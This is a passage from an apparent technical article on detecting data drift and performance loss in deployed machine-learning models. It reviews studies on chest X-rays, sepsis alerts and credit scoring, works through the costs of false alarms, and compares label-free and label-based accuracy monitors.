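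Oda's analysis of the insect recordings helps explain why input monitors work on them. At each of the five changes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new inputs was between 0.26 and 0.31 nats, more than ten times that of the bank's chatbot messages. The relation between input and label also changed, contributing another 0.13 to 0.24 nats. An input alarm on this stream therefore coincides with real concept drift. But the experimenters controlled the temperatures, so the result does not show how often the two kinds of change coincide elsewhere.

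### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used a natural shift in hospital data to compare alarms with accuracy in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They had 239,235 chest X-rays, taken from 2016 to 2020 in Mississauga, Ontario, and a neural network that looks for 14 conditions. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, it caused an unusual pattern of lung damage, and fewer patients came in with other diseases.

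For each image, their monitor combined the model's 14 outputs with 512 numbers summarising the image. It used an MMD test at the 5% level to compare two windows of 500 images. Each window normally covered 30 days, with a 30-day gap between them, and both moved forward in time. After a delay, the monitor detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, as one with a moving reference should.

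The model's AUROC, which measures how well it separates patients with a condition from those without it, hardly changed when averaged over the 14 conditions. By this measure, the alarms were nuisance alarms. But the average covers only existing conditions, so it does not measure whether the model would recognise a new disease. The labels also came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can make such software less reliable. They did not correct for repeated tests, so some alarms could have occurred by chance.

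Kore and colleagues then created artificial shifts by adding patients from one group to windows of 4,000 images. An increase of 5% in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65, and they could not explain the difference. AUROC again stayed stable in most cases. When they added patients from one hospital site, average performance scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions were more sensitive, so a stable average can hide a decline on one disease.

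Smaller windows missed some of these shifts. The monitor detected a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 images in each window, but with 500 the p-value never fell below 0.1. Since 500 images were enough to detect the shift during the pandemic, COVID-19 probably changed the X-rays far more than the extra male patients did.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) followed up by asking whether a larger shift in such images means more harm. They altered 2,000 public chest X-rays in 30 ways, applying ten kinds of change, such as blur and rotation, at three strengths each. They gave the images to two public models and ran two monitors on windows of 200 images. One monitor compared the models' embeddings, compressed to 64 numbers, and the other compared five of the models' outputs.

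The embedding monitor raised alarms in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each raised alarms in 3% to 7% of windows, so false alarms do not explain the difference. Badea and colleagues measured harm by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. They then tried to predict this harm from each monitor's score, testing on a model and a kind of alteration not used in fitting.

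The embedding scores predicted harm no better than a guess based on the average harm from the other alterations. The change in the average predicted probabilities had a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for the guess. But when Badea and colleagues measured harm by the fall in AUROC instead, this signal did worse than the guess, and an embedding score had the lowest error. A signal that helps predict one kind of loss may therefore not help predict another.

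Badea and colleagues also constructed shifts that changed the models' 1,024-number embeddings but not their outputs, so the shifts could not do any harm. For example, if a model's output is the sum of two internal numbers, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output the same. The embedding monitor raised an alarm in all six tests and the output monitor in none.

A higher threshold would not solve this problem, because the scores overlap: the harmless changes scored between 0.04 and 0.74, and the altered images between 0.001 and 0.80. Setting the threshold above all six harmless changes would also exclude nearly all of the altered images. Even when the images changed, typically only about 13% of the change in the embeddings, measured by squared size, could affect the five outputs.

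Embedding monitors can also miss harmful shifts. In a further test, Badea and colleagues shifted the outputs of two other neural networks by changing the embeddings as little as possible. The larger shifts worsened the Brier score, and the output monitor detected all of them while the embedding monitor detected none.

The two main models were fairly weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. The two other networks reached about 0.77, and the embedding monitor again raised alarms over every harmless change. All of these shifts were artificial, so the 97% and 52% alarm rates may not hold for natural changes in hospitals.

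### Errors that tuning can and cannot remove

Poor settings explain some of the failures in these experiments. Lukats and colleagues tried many settings for each detector and discarded any run in which the detector never raised an alarm or raised alarms at regular intervals. This removed half of UDetect's runs and nearly two fifths of OCDD's. Many of the discarded OCDD runs used thresholds that OCDD's designers recommend.

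Window size was the most common cause of these errors. Detectors with small windows reacted to noise. With large windows, the next change could arrive before a detector had refilled its windows after the previous alarm, so it raised another alarm as soon as they were full. A team can correct these errors, and the near-constant PSI alarms that Singh found in small batches, by changing the settings. Larger windows would also help with small demographic shifts like those in the X-ray study, if the hospital takes enough images to fill them.

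Tuning a detector to prevent false alarms can also make it miss real changes. Oda tried to tune the error-tracking detectors so that they raised no false alarms on unchanging streams. With this tuning, the Page–Hinkley test missed every change in one of the two kinds of concept drift, and ADWIN missed 60% of them. DDM and a variant called EDDM raised false alarms at every setting Oda tried.

A threshold that works on past data may also fail on new data. Oda calibrated a version of WATCH, a monitor that uses conformal martingales, so that it raised no false alarms on a set of unchanging artificial streams. It then raised false alarms on two of five new streams of the same kind. The sample is small and the test used Oda's own version of WATCH, but real data usually vary more from one period to the next than these streams do.

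Better settings would not have helped the input monitors detect concept drift in the simulations, because the distribution of the inputs did not change. The embedding monitor also raised alarms for shifts that did not reduce accuracy. To avoid these, it would need to measure something closer to the model's outputs.

### Broken pipelines, new scanners and outdated test samples

Input monitors should be most useful when a data pipeline breaks. Suppose a supplier starts sending a lender applicants' yearly incomes instead of monthly ones. Nearly every applicant moves into the top income bin, and the PSI rises sharply as soon as a window fills, long before any borrower defaults. Cases of a monitor catching such a fault are hard to find in published research, perhaps because companies seldom publish their mistakes.

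The size of an alarm is also a poor guide to the harm from a broken pipeline. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes feature drift as only weakly correlated with loss of performance. In its example, a failed join between two tables, which leaves a whole group of columns empty, may do little harm, while a short delay in updating another feature may do a lot. A monitor that counts missing values would detect the empty columns immediately but could easily miss the delay, because yesterday's account balances have almost the same distribution as today's, even though each customer's balance may be wrong.

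The evidence on new medical scanners is similarly limited, although researchers have built monitors that could detect them. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study from September 2026, describes several. One of them, CheXstray, combines the technical data stored with each image, the model's predicted probabilities and a compressed version of the image. Another, by Roschewitz and colleagues, checks the model's predictions for the effects of changes in how scanners produce images. Kore and colleagues kept only images from the ten most common devices, which produced about 98% of all the images, so their study provides little evidence of how well a monitor would detect a new device.

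The tests on aerial photographs described earlier are somewhat better evidence because the alarms coincided with a real loss of accuracy, but the false-alarm rate is uncertain.

Kore and colleagues also argue that input monitors are useful even when a team has labels, because the labelled sample can become outdated. Suppose a hospital checks its model every month on 90 men and 10 women, which matches its usual mix of patients. The model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women, so the measured error rate is about 9%. If women become 90% of patients, the true error rate rises to about 19%, but the monthly check still gives 9%. A monitor that tracks patients' sex would detect the change, and the hospital could then label a sample that matches its current patients.

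## What false alarms and missed shifts cost

Every alarm takes the team time to investigate, and the investigation helps only if it uncovers a harmful shift in time to prevent some of the damage. Because harmful shifts are rare, even a good monitor can raise more useless alarms than useful ones.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a harmful shift begins in 2% of weeks, and the monitor catches 80% of these shifts and raises an alarm in 5% of the other weeks. In 1,000 weeks there are 20 harmful shifts, and the monitor catches 16. The other 980 weeks produce 49 alarms. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, or about 25%, come from harmful shifts.

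If each investigation takes two days, the 65 alarms take 130 days of work, or about eight days for each shift caught. If a day of an engineer's time costs $1,000, for example, investigating the alarms is worthwhile only if catching a shift saves more than about $8,000.

In general, let π be the share of weeks in which a harmful shift begins, s the share of these shifts that the monitor catches, a the share of other weeks with an alarm, and c the cost of an investigation. Then

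break-even saving = c × [1 + (1 − π)a / (πs)]

The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Alarms that are real | Break-even saving per caught shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8.1 days |
| The monitor catches every harmful shift | 29% | 6.9 days |
| The monitor catches only 40% of them | 14% | 14.3 days |
| Alarms in 1% of other weeks | 62% | 3.2 days |
| Alarms in 20% of other weeks | 8% | 26.5 days |
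| Harmful shifts in 10% of weeks | 64% | 3.1 days |
| Harmful shifts in 0.5% of weeks | 7% | 26.9 days |
| Each investigation takes half a day | 25% | 2.0 days |

Detecting every harmful shift lowers the break-even saving by only about a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate in weeks without a harmful shift from 5% to 1% lowers it by five days. The team can set a stricter threshold and speed up investigations, but it can't control how often harmful shifts occur, which matters just as much as the false-alarm rate.

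The 5% limit covers both false and nuisance alarms. A single weekly test at the 5% level would reach that limit with false alarms alone, so any nuisance alarms would push the total above it.

The saving also depends on how soon the team would have noticed the shift anyway. If a shift costs half an engineer's day for every day it lasts, the alarm has to bring the repair forward by at least 16 days. That is impossible if labels arrive the next day, but easy at many financial institutions, which can take six months or longer to confirm a suspected problem from labels, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*.

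A monitor can be worth running and still have the wrong threshold. In the earlier ten-bin example, tightening the significance level from 5% to 0.25% cut the power from 80% to 43%. If a shift lasts and the reference is fixed, each weekly test is another chance to detect it, so the average time to detection rises from about 1.3 weeks to 2.3. Over 1,000 weeks, the stricter level saves 93 days of work by avoiding about 47 false alarms, but each of the 20 harmful shifts runs about a week longer. The stricter level is therefore better if a week of an undetected shift does less harm than losing about four days of work.

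The same arithmetic applies to a model's own alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluates a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospital stays. The model caught 62% of these cases and raised false alerts in about 12% of the other stays, so it raised six false alerts for every true one.

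### Ignored alerts

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who run models in production and reported the results in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) and *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024). The engineers often set alerts on every input and output column, and tracked measures such as the KL divergence to catch subtler changes. The data problem they discussed most was alerts that went off while the model was performing adequately.

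One engineer told the interviewers, "You typically ignore most alerts", estimated that 90% needed no immediate action, and could recall only one critical alert in years. At another company, new team members dreaded their first week on call, so each rotation included a second person who watched and asked questions. The company was also building a tool to learn from past responses which alerts engineers could safely ignore. None of the engineers said their company had found alert settings that worked.

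These are the recollections of a small group, and the 90% is one person's estimate, but other research supports the general complaint. In a survey of 91 practitioners, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) found that monitoring adds to their workload and causes alert fatigue (ignoring alerts because there are so many). *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, warns that some teams respond by disabling their monitors.

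Ignoring alarms reduces the monitor's power in practice. In the example above, engineers who ignore half of the alarms at random halve both the work and the number of shifts they catch. The break-even saving is still eight days, but they catch only 40% of harmful shifts. If they ignore 90% of the alarms, they catch 8%.

Teams can reduce the number of alerts without raising every threshold. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners. One team acted on a shift only when several signals moved together, such as a feature's share of missing values and the model's predictions. The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists merging alerts that share a cause among the open problems. If one broken table feeds 20 features, for instance, the team needs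 only one alert.

Some of the engineers in the interview study were not very worried about slow drift because they retrained their models often, at one company every day. For such a team, the monitor is useful mainly for detecting sudden faults. A lender that waits two years for its labels cannot rely on frequent retraining in this way.

### Needless retraining

Retraining in response to a doubtful alarm uses up labels and can make the model worse. In *What Changed?*, Oda simulated a covariate shift in which retraining took 2,000 labels and barely raised accuracy.

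A practitioner in one of the focus groups described a worse outcome. A temporary event affected the training data, and the retrained model adapted to it. When the pattern it had learned disappeared, the model's performance fell.

Retraining is also harmful if a fault in the data caused the alarm. For example, the lender whose supplier sent yearly incomes instead of monthly ones might retrain its model on the yearly figures. When the supplier corrects the mistake, the new model will treat every applicant as if their income had fallen by more than 90%.

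An automatic response to a false alarm can lower accuracy even without retraining. Some systems send inputs that fail a data check to a simpler fallback model. Each input rejected needlessly then gets a prediction that is probably worse than the main model's.

### A sepsis model in the pandemic

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from its sepsis model because nurses had reported that there were too many. The model came from Epic, a supplier of medical-records software. In a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues blame changes in the patients for the spurious alerts. They write that the shift altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would make it concept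 drift as well as a change in the inputs. Presumably many feverish patients now had COVID-19 instead.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared sepsis alerts in the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case in four health systems, including Michigan's. Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts a day (1,363, up from 953). The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

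Part of this rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share to 14%. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we cannot tell from the counts whether the additional alerts were false. They point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of resources.

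The weekly figures suggest how a monitor of the model's alerts would have performed. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. Two weeks after the first case, it was 15%. A threshold based on the earlier weeks would have detected this rise about a week before Michigan's pause. But the PSI between the old and new shares was only 0.03 then and didn't pass 0.10 until a week later, so a monitor with the customary cut-off of 0.10 would have been no faster than the nurses. These figures combine all 24 hospitals, and Michigan's own may have differed.

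A slower shift can go unnoticed for years. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tests a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis than in the original period and wrongly flagged seven more patients. In a unit that admits 1,000 patients a year, that would mean 10 more missed cases and 70 more false alerts.

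### Three weeks of wrong credit scores

The cost of a sudden fault can grow quickly. According to a consent order from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025), the credit bureau Equifax made a faulty code change on 17 March 2022 that caused some scoring models to receive inputs calculated from a fixed date instead of the current one. The fault lasted until 8 April, although Equifax (2022) gave the end date as 6 April in a public statement.

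Equifax found that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low. For 139,000 of them, the error was 25 points or more. The CFPB concluded that lenders might have offered thousands of people worse terms as a result. If the errors were spread evenly over the 22 days, each extra day affected about 27,000 people.

Equifax paid $725,000 to settle a complaint by New York's attorney general about this error, as National Mortgage News reported. The CFPB also imposed a $15 million penalty, but its case summary, *Equifax Inc and Equifax Information Services LLC*, lists other violations too, such as poor handling of consumers' disputes.

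This was a fault in the pipeline, with no change in the population, and a divergence monitor might have missed it. If the fixed date was only slightly wrong, the distribution of each input would hardly have moved. Before releasing the change, the company could have run the same people's records through the old and new code and compared each person's scores, which would have been a better check.

### Are most drift alarms pipeline faults?

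The common claim that most drift alarms come from faults in the data pipeline probably goes back to *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), Chip Huyen's notes for a Stanford course. Huyen writes that internal errors cause a large percentage of apparent shifts. The only source cited, in a footnote, is an estimate by the chief technology officer of an unnamed monitoring company that human errors cause 80% of the drifts its service captures.

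This evidence is weak because the estimate comes from one executive whose company sells monitoring, and the notes include no supporting counts. "Human errors" may also include mistakes outside the data pipeline, such as deploying the wrong version of a model.

Huyen's notes also describe a review by the engineers Daniel Papasian and Todd Underwood of 96 failures in a large machine-learning pipeline at Google. Sixty of the failures had causes not directly related to machine learning. But the review covered only actual failures, and many drift alarms go off when nothing has failed.

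The focus groups provide better evidence that pipeline faults are common. In six of the seven, data integrity problems emerged as the main kind of failure. But this evidence is also about failures, not alarms. The share of alarms that come from pipeline faults must also vary with the monitor's settings, since nearly all the alarms from a monitor with small windows can be due to chance. The claim may be true for some teams, but it has little support as a general rule.

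### How to respond to an alarm

The pipeline is still the best place to start. Checking it is usually quick, requires no labels, and keeps the team from labelling corrupted data or retraining on it. The team should look for missing or impossible values, tables that have stopped updating, and code or configuration changes that coincide with the shift.

This check can take much longer if nobody has recorded how data flow through the system. One team in the focus groups spent two weeks tracing a fault to a configuration change in how it loaded source data. If every investigation took ten working days, the break-even saving in the first example would rise from eight days to 41. Another team had a graph of each step from source tables to features and used it to quickly find a filter that was discarding data.

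The divergence score alone cannot distinguish a pipeline fault from a change in the population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, or because a failed join between two tables has filled in zeros. If people are listening less, they are more likely to leave, and the service may need to retrain or recalibrate its model. A failed join does not affect who will leave, so the service only needs to repair it. The service can tell which has happened by counting the users whose records failed to match. To judge how urgent the repair is, it can introduce the same fault into older labeled data and measure how much worse the model performs.

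If the pipeline seems sound, the team should find out which inputs changed, when, and for whom. A national holiday may affect customers in one country, while a fault in a shared system is likely to affect everyone. One team in the focus groups saw predictions shift in every subgroup and traced the problem to an outage in a system that supplied its data. Colleagues may also know about a cause that isn't in the data, such as a marketing campaign. Finlayson and colleagues give hospitals a checklist of possible causes, including new diagnostic codes, a merger that brings in rural patients, and a celebrity's illness that prompts people with few symptoms to seek tests.

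The next step is to label a small random sample of recent inputs to check whether the model has become worse. Suppose its error rate on the reference data was 10%. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires about 70 labels to detect a rise to 20% with 80% power, about 250 to detect a rise to 15%, and about 1,500 to detect a rise to 12%. If the shift mainly involves a small group, the team should sample that group separately, because a random sample may include too few of its members. In the earlier lending example, 250 random applications would include only about 18 from recent immigrants.

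Reliable labels can be hard to get. One company in the interview study had junior analysts label data, but their labels often conflicted. For loans, no expert can supply the label early, so a lender may have to rely on partial evidence such as missed payments.

The team should consider changing the model only after these steps. Oda recommends retraining if P(Y|X) has changed. If only the inputs have changed, Oda recommends reweighting or recalibrating, which means adjusting the predicted probabilities to match how often the outcomes occur. If the old and new inputs hardly overlap, the team needs to collect more data first. If the labelled sample shows no meaningful loss of accuracy, the team can leave the model alone, but if the change is permanent, it should update the reference window so that the same nuisance alarm doesn't keep returning.

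Sometimes a team should withdraw the model before it finishes investigating, as Michigan did after the nurses' reports. If 25% of alarms are real, pausing the model during each investigation makes sense only if a failing model does at least four times as much harm per day as a paused one, both compared with a working model. Some of the engineers in the interview study kept an older or simpler model ready to take over, which makes a pause less harmful.

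## Monitors that estimate harm instead of change

A team can estimate directly whether its model has become worse, instead of testing whether the inputs have changed. This requires either new labels or an assumption about the shift, because inputs alone don't determine a model's accuracy.

### How many labels reveal a five-point drop

The simplest method is to label a random sample of recent inputs, which requires no assumption about the shift. The earlier figure of about 250 labels to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% comes from a short calculation. If the true error rate is p, the rate measured on n labels has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the team needs

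n = [(1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 × √(0.15 × 0.85)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250

A normal variable exceeds its average by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, and by more than 0.842 standard deviations 20% of the time. A five-point drop in accuracy takes more labels to detect if the model was less accurate to begin with.

| Rise in the error rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 150 |
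| 10% to 15% | 250 |
| 20% to 25% | 420 |
| 30% to 35% | 530 |

These numbers do not depend on traffic, so 250 labels are enough whether a service receives a thousand inputs a week or a billion. They hold only if the team knows the old error rate exactly. If the team estimated the 10% error rate from 1,000 held-out examples, it needs about 340 new labels.

Repeating the test every week at the 5% level would cause two or three false alarms a year. With about 520 labels a week, the team could use a 0.25% level and expect one false alarm in eight years. Alternatively, it could run a CUSUM on the labelled errors. Each label after the change supplies about 0.012 nats of evidence, so if the average run length before a false alarm is set to at least 10,000 labels, detection takes about 750 labels. At 50 labels a day, the CUSUM would detect the change in about 15 days and run for at least 200 days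 on average before a false alarm.

If a person can label an input in a minute, 250 labels take about four hours, much less than the two days of work per alarm in the earlier example. But a lender that must wait two years for outcomes cannot get labels sooner by paying for them, so it has to consider methods that don't need labels.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers assign a probability to each possible answer, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. The obvious estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new inputs, but neural networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues propose a correction called average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses labelled data from before the shift and unlabelled data from after it:

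1. Measure the model's error rate on the old data, for example 10%.
2. Find the confidence level that 10% of the old inputs fall below, for example 0.62.
3. Count the new inputs below 0.62. If they make up 17% of the total, the estimated error rate is 17%.

The number of inputs below the threshold must match the number of errors, but those inputs don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong.

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with average confidence and with a method that trains the model twice and uses how often the two versions disagree as the estimated error rate. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The ATC results use entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, instead of the highest probability.

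| Data | ATC | Average confidence | Two-model disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, natural shift | 2.9 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| Amazon product reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 | 17.9 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 4.2 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 11.4 | 26.1 | 23.5 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 18.3 | 29.9 | 29.6 |

On the ImageNet photographs, ATC is accurate enough to detect a five-point drop. When the new data contain subtypes of a class that were not in the training data, such as new breeds of dog, its typical error is much larger than that drop.

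The method assumes that the old threshold still separates the right number of inputs after the shift. Garg and colleagues prove that it does in a simple case with one reliable and one misleading feature, if the shift changes only how often the misleading feature agrees with the label and the model gives some weight to the reliable feature. The farm's model uses only the background, so it gives the reliable feature no weight. Its confidence is the same for every photograph, so the estimated accuracy stays at 90% while the true accuracy falls to 50%.

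Confidence scores also can't show which of the two explanations for the clinic's winter rise in fevers is correct. A model that was well calibrated in autumn would estimate that 13% of winter patients have flu. That estimate is right if a neighbouring clinic sent over its patients, but the true figure is 30% if flu has become more common.

### Training models to disagree

Another approach is to check whether the training data determine the right answers for the new inputs. The Detectron, a test introduced by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, needs the labelled training data and a small batch of unlabelled new inputs. It works as follows:

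1. Train a new classifier in the same way as the deployed one, but also reward it for contradicting the deployed model on the new inputs. Make this reward so small that contradicting the model on the whole batch is worth less than one more correct answer on the training data.
2. Set aside the new inputs on which the two disagree, and train another classifier on the rest. Train up to five in total.
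3. Compute the share of new inputs on which at least one classifier disagreed with the deployed model.
4. Repeat the procedure on 100 batches of ordinary held-out inputs, and raise an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than 95% of theirs.

A classifier that fits the training data can hardly differ from the deployed model on new inputs that resemble that data. But when the new inputs lie in a region that the training data barely cover, many classifiers fit the training data equally well and differ on the new inputs, so the deployed model's predictions there are partly arbitrary.

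Ginsberg and colleagues tested the Detectron on a second collection of CIFAR-10-style photographs, on tissue slides from a different hospital, and on heart patients from other health systems. The table gives the power at the 5% significance level with 10, 20 and 50 new inputs, for a version of the Detectron that measures how uncertain the classifiers are collectively.

| Data | Detectron | Classifier test | Test on the model's probabilities |
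|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 35%, 56%, 92% | 3%, 4%, 4% | 7%, 5%, 12% |
| Tissue slides | 97%, 100%, 100% | 11%, 59%, 59% | 16%, 38%, 87% |
| Heart patients | 45%, 88%, 100% | 15%, 51%, 98% | 13%, 22%, 46% |

The Detectron has impressive power for so few inputs. However, the models lost accuracy in all three cases, so the experiment does not show whether the test ignores harmless shifts. There is reason to doubt that it does, because a perfect classifier may still be right on every input that has moved away from the training data, while other classifiers that fit the training data can disagree with it.

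Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) tested the Detectron on health-survey data in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. With large samples, it raised an alarm for 98% of the harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were for harmless ones. In a similar experiment on the same data, about 60% of the shifts were harmless, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have done about as well. However, the Detectron also raised alarms on 66% of batches of 100 inputs from before any shift, when it was set to allow about 5%. This suggests a problem with the setup of the comparison, so the results may understate the Detectron's performance.

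The test can miss a harmful shift if the model is too simple. If the model is a straight line, for instance, there may be no other line that fits the training data but disagrees with it about the new inputs. With a flexible enough model, the Detectron could detect the farm's shift. A classifier that recognised the animals would fit the training labels better than the deployed model, and would disagree with it on half of the new photographs but only 10% of the old ones.

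The Detectron must train new classifiers for every batch and keep the training data available, which may be difficult for privacy reasons. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* presents D3M, which monitors a model without retraining or access to the training data. It replaces the last layer of a neural network with a Bayesian one, which represents a range of plausible models instead of a single one. For each batch, D3M draws many sets of predictions from this range and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the average prediction. It raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with batches of held-out data.

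The paper reports few alarms on harmless shifts and detection rates competitive with earlier methods, including on hospital records used to predict death within 14 days. Its guarantees for harmful and harmless shifts depend on assumptions about how the data change. D3M may also be similar to a confidence monitor. The models it samples differ only in their last layer and mostly agree, so D3M adds variety by drawing each predicted label at random from the model's probabilities. The chance that a random label differs from the usual prediction is one minus the rescaled confidence in that prediction. D3M is therefore likely to miss confident mistakes, as ATC does.

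### Predicting the errors

Amoukou and colleagues propose a different monitor, which uses a second model to predict the deployed model's errors from the inputs. Predicting errors can be easier than predicting labels, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of input that the deployed model handles badly. But averaging the predicted errors is unreliable, so the monitor uses them only to flag inputs that probably have large errors. The cut-off for flagging is chosen on old labelled data so that no more than 20% of the flags are wrong.

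Suppose 11% of the old inputs have large errors. The second model flags 10% of the old inputs, correctly for 8% and wrongly for 2%. In production, it flags 15%. If wrong flags still make up no more than 2% of inputs, at least 13% of the new inputs have large errors, more than the old 11%. The monitor repeats this calculation as inputs arrive, and allows for chance with bounds that remain valid under continuous checking.

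The false-alarm guarantee holds only if wrong flags are no more common in production than in the old data. In the experiments, this was true for only about half of the shifts. For the rest, the rate of wrong flags was often less than one percentage point higher in production.

Amoukou and colleagues also offer a more sensitive test, which they use in their main experiments. It compares the 13% with the 8% of old inputs that the second model correctly flagged, instead of with all 11%. This test can raise an alarm even when the total share of inputs with large errors has not risen. For example, if the second model flagged 12% of new inputs, at least 10% would have large errors, which exceeds 8% but not 11%.

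On simulated shifts in four datasets, this monitor detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A monitor that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results are good considering that the second models explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors.

The monitor did less well on natural shifts. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model on each US state's 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 inputs after the shift began, and 2% of its alarms were false. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been unimportant.

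The second model learns where past errors occurred, so it cannot predict a new kind of error. If borrowers in a previously safe group start to default, it still predicts small errors for them. Sanderink's test of predicted errors, described earlier, had the same weakness.

### A running bound on the error rate

If some labels do arrive, a monitor by Podkopaev and Ramdas can detect a harmful shift of any kind. It computes an upper bound on the model's error rate from held-out data, then updates a lower bound on the average error rate in production with each new label. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance. The probability that it ever raises an alarm while the shift is harmless is at most a level the team chooses, such as 5%.

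The guarantee holds even if both P(X) and P(Y|X) keep changing. It requires independent inputs and a loss with a fixed range, such as 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Late labels delay the alarm but do not invalidate it. However, the labelled inputs must represent the rest, which they may not if a lender has labels only for the applicants it accepted.

Podkopaev and Ramdas used this monitor to test which corruptions of handwritten digits harm a neural network, counting a rise of ten percentage points in the error rate as harmful. Of those tested, only moving and distorting the digits was consistently harmful, although it looks the least serious to a person. In another test, with the tolerance set at five points, fog added to photographs consistently triggered alarms only at the highest of three levels. A divergence monitor could easily have raised alarms for the lighter fog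 too.

The guarantee makes the monitor less sensitive. In one of their simulations, the upper bound from 1,000 held-out examples was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a measured rate of 10% and a tolerance of five points, the lower bound would therefore have to exceed 17.5% before the monitor raised an alarm. A lasting rise to 17% would be harmful by the team's definition but would probably never trigger one.

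The average also includes every label since monitoring began, so a late change takes a long time to register. If the error rate is 10% for the first 10,000 labels and then jumps to 20%, the running average reaches 15% only after another 10,000 labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test with each label, as CUSUM effectively does. This shortens the delay but removes the lifetime limit on false alarms.

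### Adding labels from another model

The running bound uses only labelled inputs, though unlabelled ones are usually far more numerous. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses both. It has another model supply artificial labels for the unlabelled inputs, then corrects for that model's mistakes with a few true labels.

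Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the artificial labels on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled inputs. On 100 inputs with true labels, its error rate is 15% by the true labels and 13% by the artificial ones. The artificial labels understate the error rate by about two percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 2% = 14%. The correction removes the bias of the artificial labels, so the estimate is right on average however bad they are, provided the labelled inputs are again representative.

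The method can reduce the number of labels needed, if the artificial labels are good enough. Let ρ be the correlation between a model's errors according to the true labels and its errors according to the artificial ones. With n labelled and N unlabelled inputs, and the best weighting of the two, the formulas imply

variance = (variance with true labels alone) × [1 − ρ² N/(n + N)]

Suppose the deployed model errs on 10% of inputs and there are 15 unlabelled inputs for each labelled one. If the labelling model flags as wrong 90% of the errors and 2% of the correct answers, ρ is about 0.85, and the number of labels needed to detect a five-point drop falls from 250 to roughly 80. If the labelling model flags only half of the errors and 5% of the correct answers, the team still needs about 200 labels.

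The gains in the experiments were modest. Zhang and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to photographs and used one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. The running error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the running bound on true labels alone raised one at step 800, so the new method needed about 40 fewer true labels. A monitor without labels raised no alarm.

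They also monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. Its running error rate passed the limit at step 280. The running bound on true labels raised an alarm at about step 530. The new monitor raised one at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, and at step 509 with a much smaller labelling model. By default, Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is higher than many teams would accept. Allowing a smaller chance would delay all three alarms.

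### Monitoring calibration

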